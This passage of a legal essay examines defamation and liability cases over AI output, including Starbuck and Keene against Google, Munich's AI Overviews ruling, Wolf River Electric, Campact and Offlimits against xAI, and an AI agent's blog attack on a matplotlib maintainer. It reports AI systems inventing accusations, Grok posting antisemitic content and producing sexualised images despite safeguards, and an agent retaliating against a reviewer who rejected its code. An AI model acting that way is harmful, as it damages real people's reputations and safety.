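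The judge in *Cubby* would have wanted notice of the statement itself. But it would be odd if a company could ignore a warning that its model keeps inventing crimes for one named man just because the next crime is different. That knowledge is far more specific than the general awareness of hallucination that was insufficient in *Walters*, and it seems a fair basis for arguing recklessness. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that continued false output, after executives and lawyers had actual knowledge, might be enough to show actual malice.

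Google also said the letters had gone to its lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the AI. Adams found no binding authority requiring Starbuck to find the right engineer. She added that running such a system is "certainly a team effort", and that on the present record she could not exclude the legal department from the team. The X posts were weaker evidence because they concerned Bard and statements not part of this lawsuit. She kept them in because Google had combined Bard with Gemini, and the two might share a defect.

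Google relied on the Georgia decision in *Walters* for both publication and malice. Adams was not persuaded, mainly because the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties gathered evidence and so knew what warnings the reader had seen. In Delaware, Google's disclaimers were not in the complaint or attached to the motion. Google asked the court to take notice of them, but Adams refused because she could not tell what wording had appeared, how prominently, or to whom. Google also said the Georgia test required proof that a recipient actually believed the statement, and Adams noted that Delaware does not require this.

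The allegations also differed. Starbuck alleges that Google received specific warnings and that it deliberately built its AI to defame him. Google cited no case on how a disclaimer applies to a deliberate falsehood.

Notice would work a little differently for a public post. Every chatbot output after the letters is a new statement by a company that had already been warned. A post usually goes up before anyone complains, and the single publication rule treats it as published at that moment. Leaving it up after a complaint is therefore evidence about the operator's state of mind when it was posted, and perhaps poor evidence. An account that posts the same accusation again after a complaint is in the position Starbuck says Google was in. The account's operator may also be one identifiable person, which would make malice much easier to prove than at a company of Google's size.

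### The chatbot as witness

Starbuck's evidence of deliberate design is again text from the AI. When he questioned it, it described a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. Google said manipulative prompts had produced this answer. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. She reasoned that the AI might be able to review its own programming and might have reported its findings accurately.

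The Volokh Conspiracy had already dismissed such statements as "red herrings" when the suit was filed. On this view, an AI's remarks about the facts or the law are not admissions by its maker or evidence of either, and only the company's own malice counts. This seems right on technical grounds too. A model asked about its makers' motives produces a plausible reply, shaped by its training and the wording of the question, and has no memory of what its engineers intended. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) likewise singles out the theory as the "sensational" feature of the case. Adams left room to reconsider the reply once the circumstances are known, but the letters can support a finding of malice without it.

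### What is still undecided

On damages, Google argued that Tennessee law applied because Starbuck lives there, and that Tennessee does not presume harm from a defamatory statement. Adams found that Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury even without financial loss. Starbuck had described an arrest over a threat to kill him, an FBI investigation into further death threats, and his fear of an attack on his family. His claim therefore survived under either state's law, and Adams did not have to choose between them.

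The judge did not hold that Google defamed anyone. For this motion only, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, and the parties agreed that Starbuck is a public figure. The judge took no position on whether defamation claims over AI output are viable in what she called "murky waters". It also remains open whether the disclaimers defeat the claim and who in a large company counts as responsible for text that no one there wrote.

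Starbuck wrote on X that discovery would show "what Google knew, who knew it" and why the false statements continued, according to WFMD's *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google* (2026). No appeal, settlement or further ruling had come to light by early December 2026.

The argument from notice is now before a federal court in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog report, says that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September and that Keene, who must also prove actual malice, filed a new complaint on 14 October. Keene alleges that an Overview in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, that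 he complained that month, and that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error".

Keene says the life sentence reappeared in an Overview on 15 June 2026. That is a specific falsehood repeated a year after a complaint, which Starbuck has yet to show. Later Overviews allegedly called Keene a "drug/gun dealer" and a former drug "kingpin", so his case may also test whether a warning about one false accusation counts as a warning about the next. Google had not answered the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it.

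## Google's AI Overviews in Munich and Minnesota: false summaries shown to searchers

People who look up a company on Google often get an AI Overview, the kind of summary James Keene is suing over, without asking for one. Overviews fall somewhere between a chatbot's reply and a public post. Their wording can change from one search to the next, like a chatbot's, but Google shows them to ordinary searchers, including people who have never used a chatbot.

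Munich's Regional Court I (LG München I) held on 28 May 2026 that false AI Overviews about two publishers were Google's own statements, and ordered the company to stop making them. In Minnesota, a solar company is suing Google for many millions of dollars over a similar mistake.

### Somebody else's scam

One of the publishers is based in Munich and has twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other, in the same group, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam").

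On 20 January 2026, a search with that word produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. A search on 26 January also produced a "Yes", in different wording. Together, the two texts stated that the publishers tricked customers into paid subscriptions, demanded money that customers had already paid, and sent bills based on phone calls that never took place. Both ended with advice on what to do.

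The publishers said the AI had mixed them up with other companies. Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention the publishers. That article was the first source listed each time, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), a close reading of the judgment.

The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still brought up much the same accusations. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, searchers were seeing Overviews with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

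### Direct and indirect responsibility

German companies, like individuals, have a legal right to their reputation, and they can ask a court to order someone to stop violating it. Such an order does not require fault. Section 1004 of the Civil Code covers anyone who causes the violation, however careful they were, so the questions of negligence and actual malice that helped to decide *Walters* did not come up in Munich. (The publishers did not ask for damages, for which German law generally does require fault.)

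The important question is whether the defendant is a direct or an indirect "interferer". A direct interferer causes the violation by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to somebody else's violation and has much narrower duties. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect interferers. It reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without them, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten their existence. A search engine therefore has to act only when a specific complaint alerts it to a violation it can recognise at first glance.

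An operator loses this lighter treatment if it adopts a statement as its own (*zu eigen machen*). Courts ask whether a reasonable average user would think the operator had visibly taken responsibility for the content, and they are supposed to be cautious about finding that it had.

EU law protects hosts in a similar way. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a service that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. This rule is close to the bookseller's standard in *Cubby* and less generous than Section 230.

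Google denied asserting anything. It said it ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information, which made it at most an indirect interferer. It called the publishers' complaints insufficient because they did not explain why the statements were false. It also argued that the accusations had some basis, since customers had complained on review sites and in forums about paid subscriptions that never arrived, unjustified payment reminders and poor service. Finally, it said the court had nothing left to forbid because the disputed text had disappeared after a machine-learning update.

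### Why the words were Google's

The judges contrasted an ordinary results page, which lists links and short extracts, with the finished answer this searcher got. It opened by confirming the suspicion, sorted the alleged misconduct under headings that none of the sources used, and ended with recommendations. The judges concluded that the answer was a new statement with its own wording and structure. They attributed it to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only party with any influence over its algorithms.

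The German approach makes it much easier to hold Google liable than the American one does, because it doesn't require anyone at the company to have read or intended the sentence.

The judges gave the most weight to the invented claims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of frequently changing their name. Google's argument that it had not adopted other people's statements failed here because no one else had made these claims.

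Some of the remaining accusations, such as that the publishers did not answer the phone, may well have come from customer reviews. The court held Google responsible for these too, saying that Google had adopted them by turning them into new statements, in words that did not appear in the reviews. This may be the most far-reaching part of the judgment. A search engine keeps its protection when it displays an angry review in the customer's own words, but if it rewrites the review as a general statement about the company, it may have to prove that the statement is true.

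Google relied on the 2018 ruling on search results and a 2013 ruling on autocomplete. LG München I accepted both rulings but found that neither applied to AI Overviews. The 2018 ruling protects search engines because people need them to use the internet. AI Overviews aren't necessary in that sense, since the links already make the internet usable. Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search at all, but they gave the court no evidence for this.

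In the 2013 case, the Federal Court of Justice found Google responsible in principle for its search suggestions, because its own program generated them. It limited that responsibility, so that Google would usually have to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges held that an Overview, which answers a question instead of suggesting one, goes clearly further than a search suggestion.

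The same facts also weaken an argument Google made against Starbuck, that a user had provoked the falsehood. The publishers said, and Google did not dispute, that Google's own software had suggested the word "scam".

The judges ruled in one sentence that Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which protects hosts, did not apply to Google. They had already decided that the Overviews were Google's own content, so Google had not acted merely as a host. They had also pointed out earlier that the Act lets national courts order even a protected host to end a violation, so the protection would not have settled the case.

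Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court was willing to assume this, but held that speakers are still responsible for a false statement even if readers could find out that it is wrong. German courts have long applied this rule to newspapers, whose front pages many people read without turning to the article inside, and more recently to website teasers. The Overview made sense by itself, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

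Judge Cason had reasoned almost the opposite way in *Walters*, where the warnings and the reader's ability to check counted in OpenAI's favor. The rulings differ partly because the Munich court considered an ordinary searcher, while Riehl was an experienced user. But their principles also conflict, since under the Munich court's reasoning, Riehl's ability to check would not have excused the accusation.

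The judges also considered what would follow if Google owed only a search engine's duties. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusations. Google would have to act only on violations that were obvious at first glance, and many falsehoods about a business are not obvious to an outsider. A company defamed this way might then have no remedy against anyone. This argument is strong for invented claims but weaker for reworded reviews, where the reviewer did say something and the publisher can at least try to pursue the reviewer.

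### Comparing a summary with its sources

The court rejected the claim that nobody can check AI text. It reasoned that a search engine operator can't easily establish whether a stranger's web page is true, because it has no contact with the author, but can compare its own summary with the source pages without outside help, using automated controls if it likes. Google had not made that comparison even after the publishers complained.

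Checking whether a cited page supports a sentence is easier than the task OpenAI's expert called unfeasible in *Walters*. In this case, the most prominent source did not contain the publishers' names. Such a check would not catch a falsehood that the AI copied accurately from a bad source, and it does not help when a chatbot answers from its training without consulting any pages.

It is less clear when Google must check its summaries. The judges said the duty might arise only after someone has pointed out a possible violation, but they left the question open because the publishers had done so twice. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that this duty to verify after a complaint may matter more to search engines than the ruling on whose statement a summary is. That seems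 right in practice. A company can accept being the author of its summaries if it has time to correct them, but it then needs staff or software that can handle complaints properly, and sending the complainant to a form is not enough.

### Free speech and the burden of proof

The sentence calling the shop "known for" dubious practices mixed fact and opinion, and the court classed it as an opinion. German law treats opinions more leniently than factual claims, and constitutional law protects them even when they are exaggerated or badly reasoned. The judges accepted that Google, though a foreign company, can in principle rely on that protection.

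They then gave the opinion little weight because it came from an algorithm and did not express the conviction of anyone at Google. They regarded the Overviews mainly as a commercial service and only secondarily as a contribution to public debate. The opinion also rested on a false factual claim, the supposed link with the other companies, which further reduced its protection. The publishers' reputation therefore outweighed the opinion.

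Google is thus responsible for the statement as its own but gets less protection for it than a speaker usually would. There is some tension in this but no contradiction, because a company can be responsible for what its product does without holding the views in its output, and free speech law exists largely to protect people who do hold views.

The burden of proof decided most of the dispute over the factual accusations. In Germany, unlike in America, a speaker whose statement seriously harms someone's reputation must show that it is true, and complaints from unknown reviewers did not prove the accusations. The publishers lost on two points. An alleged partnership with a debt collector was not damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, and the publishers had not disproved it. The other accusation appeared in neither Overview, and the court refused to ban a conclusion that readers might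 draw for themselves. Google must pay 80% of the court costs.

### The order and the appeal

For each breach of the order, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or detain its managers for up to six months. The ban covers the listed accusations as they appeared in the disputed Overviews, so a newly invented accusation would probably need a new complaint.

The court did not consider it enough that the text had already disappeared. Google had refused to give the formal promise, backed by a penalty, that usually ends such disputes in Germany, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again. The judges also declined to limit the order to German territory.

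The German ruling came in interim proceedings, where each side only has to make its facts credible, so a full trial could end differently. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported for Reuters on 12 June that Google planned to appeal. A spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way Overviews work in general. No decision on the appeal was publicly known by early December 2026.

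### Berlin disagrees, at least about perfume

On 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling, Berlin's Regional Court II took a more favourable view of Google. A perfume maker had complained that Google's AI texts presented cheaper imitations of its scents, with links to the sellers. The court held that Google did not steer the content of the texts and merely created the technical conditions for presenting what others had written. *Generieren von KI-Suchzusammenfassungen stellt keine markenmäßige Benutzung dar* (Beckmann, 2026) reproduces part of the decision.

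That is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that only Google influences the algorithms, but the cases differ. The perfume maker relied on trademark law, where the question is whether Google had used the brand in its own commercial communication. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), another law firm's comparison of the rulings, the Berlin texts also stayed close to the search results, with a link for each statement. The Munich texts contained accusations that no source had made.

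Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and doubts that a search engine should automatically become the author of information because it puts that information into fluent sentences. The firm points out that search engines have always selected and arranged what people see, and that liability for every summary could push them to suppress too much. This objection is strong against the part of the Munich judgment about reworded reviews, but it does little to help Google where the summary made a new accusation.

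Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the German courts converging on the Munich position. He cites a Hamburg order against Elon Musk's company xAI over a chatbot's false claim, and two competition-law rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm. The Frankfurt judges accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false Overview but dismissed the case because the summary was not false, as PPC Land notes. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno does not mention Berlin, so "convergence" is probably too strong for now.

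### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a company in Isanti, Minnesota, sells and installs solar panels. Around 2 September 2024, its employees found an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices, citing "recent news reports". The Overview listed hidden fees, high-pressure tactics and misleading claims about savings. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River.

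Minnesota's attorney general had sued other solar companies in 2022. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint, describes the four pages that Google cited for the claim: a newspaper article about hidden fees, a customer review, an announcement by the attorney general, and a local news story about his lawsuit. According to the company, none supported the claim, and the last two did not mention Wolf River. As in Munich, the AI appears to have applied a real accusation against some businesses to another in the same trade.

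Autocomplete played the same role. People who typed the company's name got suggestions such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". Clicking on them brought up further Overviews, one of which listed Wolf River among the lenders the state had sued, although the company says it does not lend money.

Sales staff at a Minnesota solar company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers told them they had backed out after searching on Google, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Executives tried and failed to correct the false claims with Google's tools, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*. The company sued Google for defamation in a Minnesota state court in March 2025.

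The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company does not seem to be a public figure and apparently has evidence of real losses. On 5 March 2025, a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract over the Overviews even though Wolf River's chief executive had told the customer they were false. Mark Walters had no evidence of a lost customer like this. If Wolf River is not a public figure, it would usually need to prove only negligence. It may also have a better argument than Walters did about what reasonable care requires, because the comparison the Munich judges described would have shown that two of the cited pages never named the company. No American court has adopted that comparison as the standard of care, and Wolf River would probably need an expert to support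 it.

The size of the losses is much less certain. In a letter served with the complaint, Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, or about 165 contracts the size of the one above. By June 2025 its estimate had risen to between $110 million and $210 million. Google will presumably ask how many customers left because of the Overviews rather than for other reasons, such as the poor reviews that really were about Wolf River.

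So far the judges have ruled only on which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court on 9 June 2025. A company sued in another state can usually do this if more than $75,000 is at stake, and large defendants tend to prefer federal judges, who have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily. Google had thirty days to make the move from when it could tell how much was at stake. It said it had met the deadline, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the thirty days began on 14 March, with the $24.7 million letter. He sent the case back to state court on 9 January 2026, and no later ruling was publicly known by early December.

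## Grok on X: an AI account that posts in public

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in November 2023, also has an account on the social network X. Its answers there stay up under its own name for anyone to read, whereas an AI Overview disappears when the searcher closes the page.

### How @grok posts

A user types "@grok" in a post, usually with a question such as "is this real?" The software passes the post and the surrounding thread to the model, which writes a reply that appears on X. No person reads the reply first, although xAI's technical staff monitor the account's general behavior. The replies are often under 450 characters, according to Czopek (2025), *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

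Many people use the account to check facts, so its mistakes carry more weight than a stranger's. BOOMLive's *Grok pulled offline then reappears* reports that the Indian fact-checkers had found Grok misidentifying people in images and treating manipulated pictures as genuine during India's military operation against Pakistan in May 2025. Users can also talk to Grok privately, in an app, on a website or in a tab on X. A false accusation there would have one reader, as in *Walters*.

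Of the four possible defendants, only the user is outside the xAI corporate group. X became part of xAI in March 2025 through a $33 billion share deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). The group therefore develops the model, operates the account and hosts the posts, though through separate companies. It also writes instructions specifically for the public account and publishes them on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it now goes by SpaceXAI.

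### Campact v. xAI

On 6 August 2025 @grok replied to a German user with a list of five institutions that supposedly depended on state funding, or had done so at some time since 2005. One was Campact, an association that organizes political campaigns. Its entry read, in translation, "High share from federal funds; politically active." The post cited parliamentary reports and *Tagesschau*, Germany's best-known television news programme.

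Campact is funded by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. The association learned of the claim only because the exchange was visible on X, according to *Campact v. XAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It would probably never have known if Grok had given the same answer in a private chat.

Campact asked Hamburg's regional court for an interim injunction, a quick order that protects someone's rights until a full trial. On 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025, case 324 O 461/25) ordered xAI to stop making or spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 per breach. The post was still online seven weeks after it first appeared, and the judges cited this continuing harm as a reason to decide without a hearing.

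The German court first had to establish that it could hear a case against an American company. It found that it could because the post was in German, appeared under a German post, addressed German users and concerned a German association. It then found that an average reader would understand the post to mean that Campact receives state money for its work. Campact denied receiving any, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was true. The court gave xAI the opportunity to respond, but the company offered nothing on this point.

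An American court might have stopped there and ruled for xAI. Campact would have had to prove that the claim was false and that xAI was at fault, and perhaps also that receiving public money is discreditable at all. (The order does not explain why it is. Presumably a group that campaigns on political issues loses credibility if readers think the government pays for it.)

The judges held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. They saw no reason to assume that X users discount the account's statements because a machine writes them. They wrote that users will instead give those statements particular weight, because the AI itself points out that its statements rest on facts.

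The Georgia judge in *Walters* found that a reasonable reader would not take ChatGPT's output as fact, partly because of general warnings about errors, while the Hamburg court counted a general assurance of accuracy against xAI. These rulings are compatible, since a company that can benefit from telling readers to be careful should also be held responsible for telling them to rely on what they read. However, the Hamburg judges did not say where Grok gives this assurance, and they had no evidence of how far X users trust it. The post did list its sources, which at least invites trust.

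The court held that xAI, as the account's operator, has to answer for the statements and had "at any rate" adopted them as its own (*zu eigen gemacht*) by presenting them there. It gave no further reasons. German courts developed this test for people who display someone else's words, such as a website owner who publishes a guest's article among his own, but nobody else had written this post. "At any rate" suggests that the judges thought the statements might have been xAI's from the beginning and saw no need to decide. Eight months later, the Munich judges treated Google's summaries directly as Google's own content.

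Under the Hamburg reasoning, whoever runs the account is responsible for its posts. X does not adopt its users' posts merely by showing them, because those accounts belong to other people. Someone who connected another company's model to an account in their own name would be in xAI's position under this reasoning. In a competition ruling of May 2026, the appeal court in Hamm took a similar view of a company's chatbot that had given the managing directors specialist titles they did not hold. According to the law firm CMS, the court held that the company would have been responsible even if it had supplied the chatbot only with correct data.

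*Campact* offers limited guidance because the reasons run to only nine short paragraphs and the court relied on xAI's silence to decide whether the claim was true. The judges did not discuss whether the Digital Services Act protects xAI as a host, whether the user who asked the question shares responsibility, or whether xAI can invoke freedom of expression. heise online reported that xAI cannot invoke it, but the Munich court later accepted that Google can, at least in principle. As in Munich, the ban covers only specific wording, here the parts of the post that the court underlined.

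No court appears to have confirmed the order. heise online reported that the main proceedings were still pending and that xAI could challenge the injunction. Hogan Lovells and the legal database that supplied the published text both list the order's finality as unknown. No later ruling in the case was publicly known by early December 2026.

After the order, Grok correctly told heise online that taxes do not fund Campact and added that false claims about this keep circulating. It did not mention that it had helped circulate them. When the reporter asked about the injunction, Grok replied that it adjusts its responses to comply with the law. This reply is poor evidence of what xAI changed because it is a chatbot's text about itself, like the "engineered bias" text that Starbuck got from Google's AI.

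### Repeating a rumour about a Texas legislator

It is unclear from the order whether Grok invented the claim that Campact received federal money or took it from somebody's post. The origin is clearer in a Texas episode two weeks earlier. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, announced in June 2025 that he would run for re-election, then dropped out on 22 July. People on X began speculating about a sex scandal, and some asked @grok what a post was hinting at. It replied that the post was "likely referring to" Capriglione and to "rumors of a scandal involving an affair with a stripper."

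In the Houston Chronicle column *AI bot scooped story on a politician's affair*, Tomlinson (2025) notes that this came before any news report. Current Revolt, a small political site, was still preparing an interview with a woman who said she had been in a long relationship with Capriglione and that he had paid for abortions. His lawyer threatened to sue the site, but it published anyway. Capriglione then acknowledged the affair, denied paying for an abortion and said he would pursue legal remedies.

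The word "rumors" would not protect xAI any more than "people are saying" protects a newspaper, because the question is whether the rumoured conduct happened, not whether the rumour was really going around. The affair turned out to be real, so Capriglione could not win a defamation suit over a statement that he had one. But xAI was lucky, because its account had passed on speculation before anyone had put evidence on the record, and had apparently supplied the name that the post left out.

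If the rumour had been false, Capriglione, as an elected official, would still have had to prove actual malice. He would have faced the same obstacle as Walters, because no one at xAI had read the reply. A private person suing for negligence would have a stronger case, because it is hard to see how a company could defend a system that responds to a hint about an unnamed person's private life by guessing who the person is.

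Texas relaxes the rule on repeating defamatory statements for newspapers, other periodicals and broadcasters that accurately report someone else's allegation on a matter of public concern. xAI would have to persuade a court that this exception covers an AI account. Thomas Leatherbury, who directs a First Amendment clinic at Southern Methodist University, told Tomlinson that a person could sue the bot's owner. He thought a Texas law against suits meant to silence critics would also apply, "assuming bots have rights to free speech."

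Leatherbury expected the same law to protect Current Revolt unless Capriglione could show that the site had adopted and agreed with the woman's allegations, a test that resembles the German one. The site had a recorded interview in which an identifiable person told her own story, whereas @grok put the rumour into its own words without attributing it to anyone. It remains unsettled whether Section 230 would help xAI with a post that draws on what other users wrote.

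### July 2025 and the promise to check before posting

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, two weeks before the Capriglione posts, @grok began praising Hitler, accepted the name "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to "extreme leftist activism". It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour, according to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), a complaint to Musk from members of both parties in Congress.

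Defamation law provides little remedy for posts like these, because a slur against a whole people is rarely about any one plaintiff. The episode is relevant here because of what xAI did afterwards.

That evening the @grok account posted a statement that xAI was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X." News organizations disagreed about whose statement it was. Czopek attributes it to Grok, Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) to the chatbot's account, and CBS News to the company. xAI says it switched off the automatic replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. The statement went up about 45 minutes later, so an employee probably wrote it. Under the Hamburg reasoning xAI would be responsible for it in either case, but the confusion shows a practical problem with letting a company and its model post from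 one account.

xAI apologized at length on 12 July, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported for CNN. It traced the behaviour to an update that had run for sixteen hours and reactivated old instructions. One of these told the bot that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. A third told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. Together, xAI said, they made the account follow extremist posts already in a thread when it should have refused. Musk's explanation was shorter: Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts."

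The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people did not appear in the published history of xAI's instructions. That fits the explanation that leftover code had added it. It also means an outsider who read every published instruction could not have foreseen the problem. xAI had started publishing the instructions in May, after the account inserted claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and taxes. The company blamed those replies on an unauthorized change and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the instructions without review.

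Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence in the instructions can change how such a system answers everybody. A bad edit to a private chatbot produces many bad conversations, but for an account like @grok it produces many public posts within hours. A negligence claim would therefore naturally focus on the edit. A plaintiff who could not show that anyone knew of a particular post might still be able to show that xAI knew from the May incident how much damage an unreviewed change could do.

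xAI's statements described two safeguards. One was testing the system before release to see whether it tends to behave badly. The other was a ban on hate speech "before Grok posts", which implies a check on each reply before it is posted. The apology gave details only of the first. xAI deleted the old instructions, reran the threads that had triggered the posts, and added monitoring and further steps before release. xAI said it had already been testing the account before every change. It did not explain how the filter on individual replies would work, and it did not answer when PolitiFact asked what steps it was taking. The members of Congress also asked only about testing before release.

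xAI had publicly accepted that it could stop a post before anyone saw it. That weakens an argument that helped OpenAI in *Walters*, where its expert testified without contradiction that no one could feasibly check each answer. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove that the defendant was negligent before. Under the federal rules, however, courts may admit such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

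It shows less than a plaintiff like Campact would need. A hate speech filter looks for recognizable kinds of language, which software does fairly well. The sentence about Campact's federal funds contained nothing offensive, and the reply about Capriglione reads like an ordinary summary of gossip. To stop these, the check would have to determine whether a claim about a named person or organization is supported, or block every reply that makes one.

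The filter, whatever form it took, did not end the problems. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that xAI had found similar problems in Grok 4, the model it released the day after the antisemitic posts, and had dealt with them. In August X briefly suspended @grok, an account belonging to its own corporate group, so X could evidently act as host against the account's operator when it chose to.

### Offlimits v. xAI: who has to stop the images

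The clearest ruling on responsibility for how Grok and X work together concerns images. At the end of December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images posted on the platform, and many used it to undress people in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January, xAI restricted image generation to paying users, and further technical limits followed that month.

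Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, did not think these measures worked. It sued three companies in Amsterdam: X.AI, which provides Grok; X Corp., which runs X in most of the world; and X's Irish company, which runs it in Europe. The defendants agreed that nobody should be able to make such images and insisted that Grok no longer allowed it. In Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgement* (2026), issued on 26 March, the judge found reason to doubt them. On 9 March, three days after the companies' lawyers had categorically denied the problem in writing, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man, without Grok checking whether he had consented. The companies answered that the same prompts had failed when they tried them. They also argued that no safeguard could be completely reliable, which the judge found hard to reconcile with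 their denial.

The defendants' main argument on responsibility was that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that an order to stop something does not depend on who is liable for it. X.AI controls what Grok can do, which makes it the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it shares liability with the users. The judge ordered X.AI to act even while calling it an "internet intermediary", a much smaller role than the one the Hamburg court gave it.

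This is a narrower basis for responsibility than adoption, but probably a stronger one, because a court does not have to decide whose expression the output is and a user's bad intentions do not defeat the claim. It provides no damages, so it helps people who want the output to stop more than people who have already lost clients over it.

The judge had a different reason for banning the two X companies from offering Grok on X for as long as it breaks the rules. Users can move between X and Grok with a click, and neither company had claimed that X did more to keep unlawful images off the platform than Grok did to avoid making them. By implication, a platform that blocked the images as they were posted might have avoided the ban even if the model still produced them.

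Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, and the judge remarked that the companies would pay nothing if their safeguards worked as claimed. The order protects people who live in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies worldwide in practice because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. The ruling is interim, like the Hamburg order, but here the defendants appeared and argued their case. The judge relied on data protection law for images of real people, and on a general duty of care for sexual images of children, including invented ones. A false sentence about a named person could also raise data protection questions, but the judge had no reason to consider them.

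xAI continues to place responsibility on users. In July 2026 it went to court against one of them for the first time. It accuses the man, who lives in South Carolina, of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Other plaintiffs, including the one in *St. Clair v. xAI*, blame the company. Later that month a British member of parliament, Jess Asato, asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reported. A victory over the man in South Carolina would not answer her claim, because xAI can hold a user to account and still be the only one able to change what Grok does.

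## The MJ Rathbun agent: a blog post attacking a software volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article on its own blog attacking Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had turned down its code. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions on a computer, such as running commands and publishing files. The person who ran MJ Rathbun came forward without giving a name. If that person's account is true, nobody asked for the article or read it before it went up. One corporate group developed Grok, ran its X account and hosted its posts, but separate parties held those roles for MJ Rathbun.

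### A rejected code change

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review proposed code changes and decide which to accept. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the first of four blog posts about the affair, that AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. Matplotlib therefore required all new code to have a human involved who could show that they understood it.

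On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to make some of the code run faster. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, the agent's first attempt replaced one command in all 52 places where it occurred, and the automated checks failed almost at once. A more cautious version followed, with a claimed speed gain of up to 36%. The copy of the request in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* shows that this figure came from the project's own description of the task. Shambaugh had written the description and taken the measurements himself, which took longer than making the change would have. He had left the change undone as an easy first task for a new programmer.

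Shambaugh closed the request with a note that the task was for human contributors. The agent then searched his GitHub record and, on 11 February, published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It linked to the post in a comment under the closed request, which Willison (2026) quotes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

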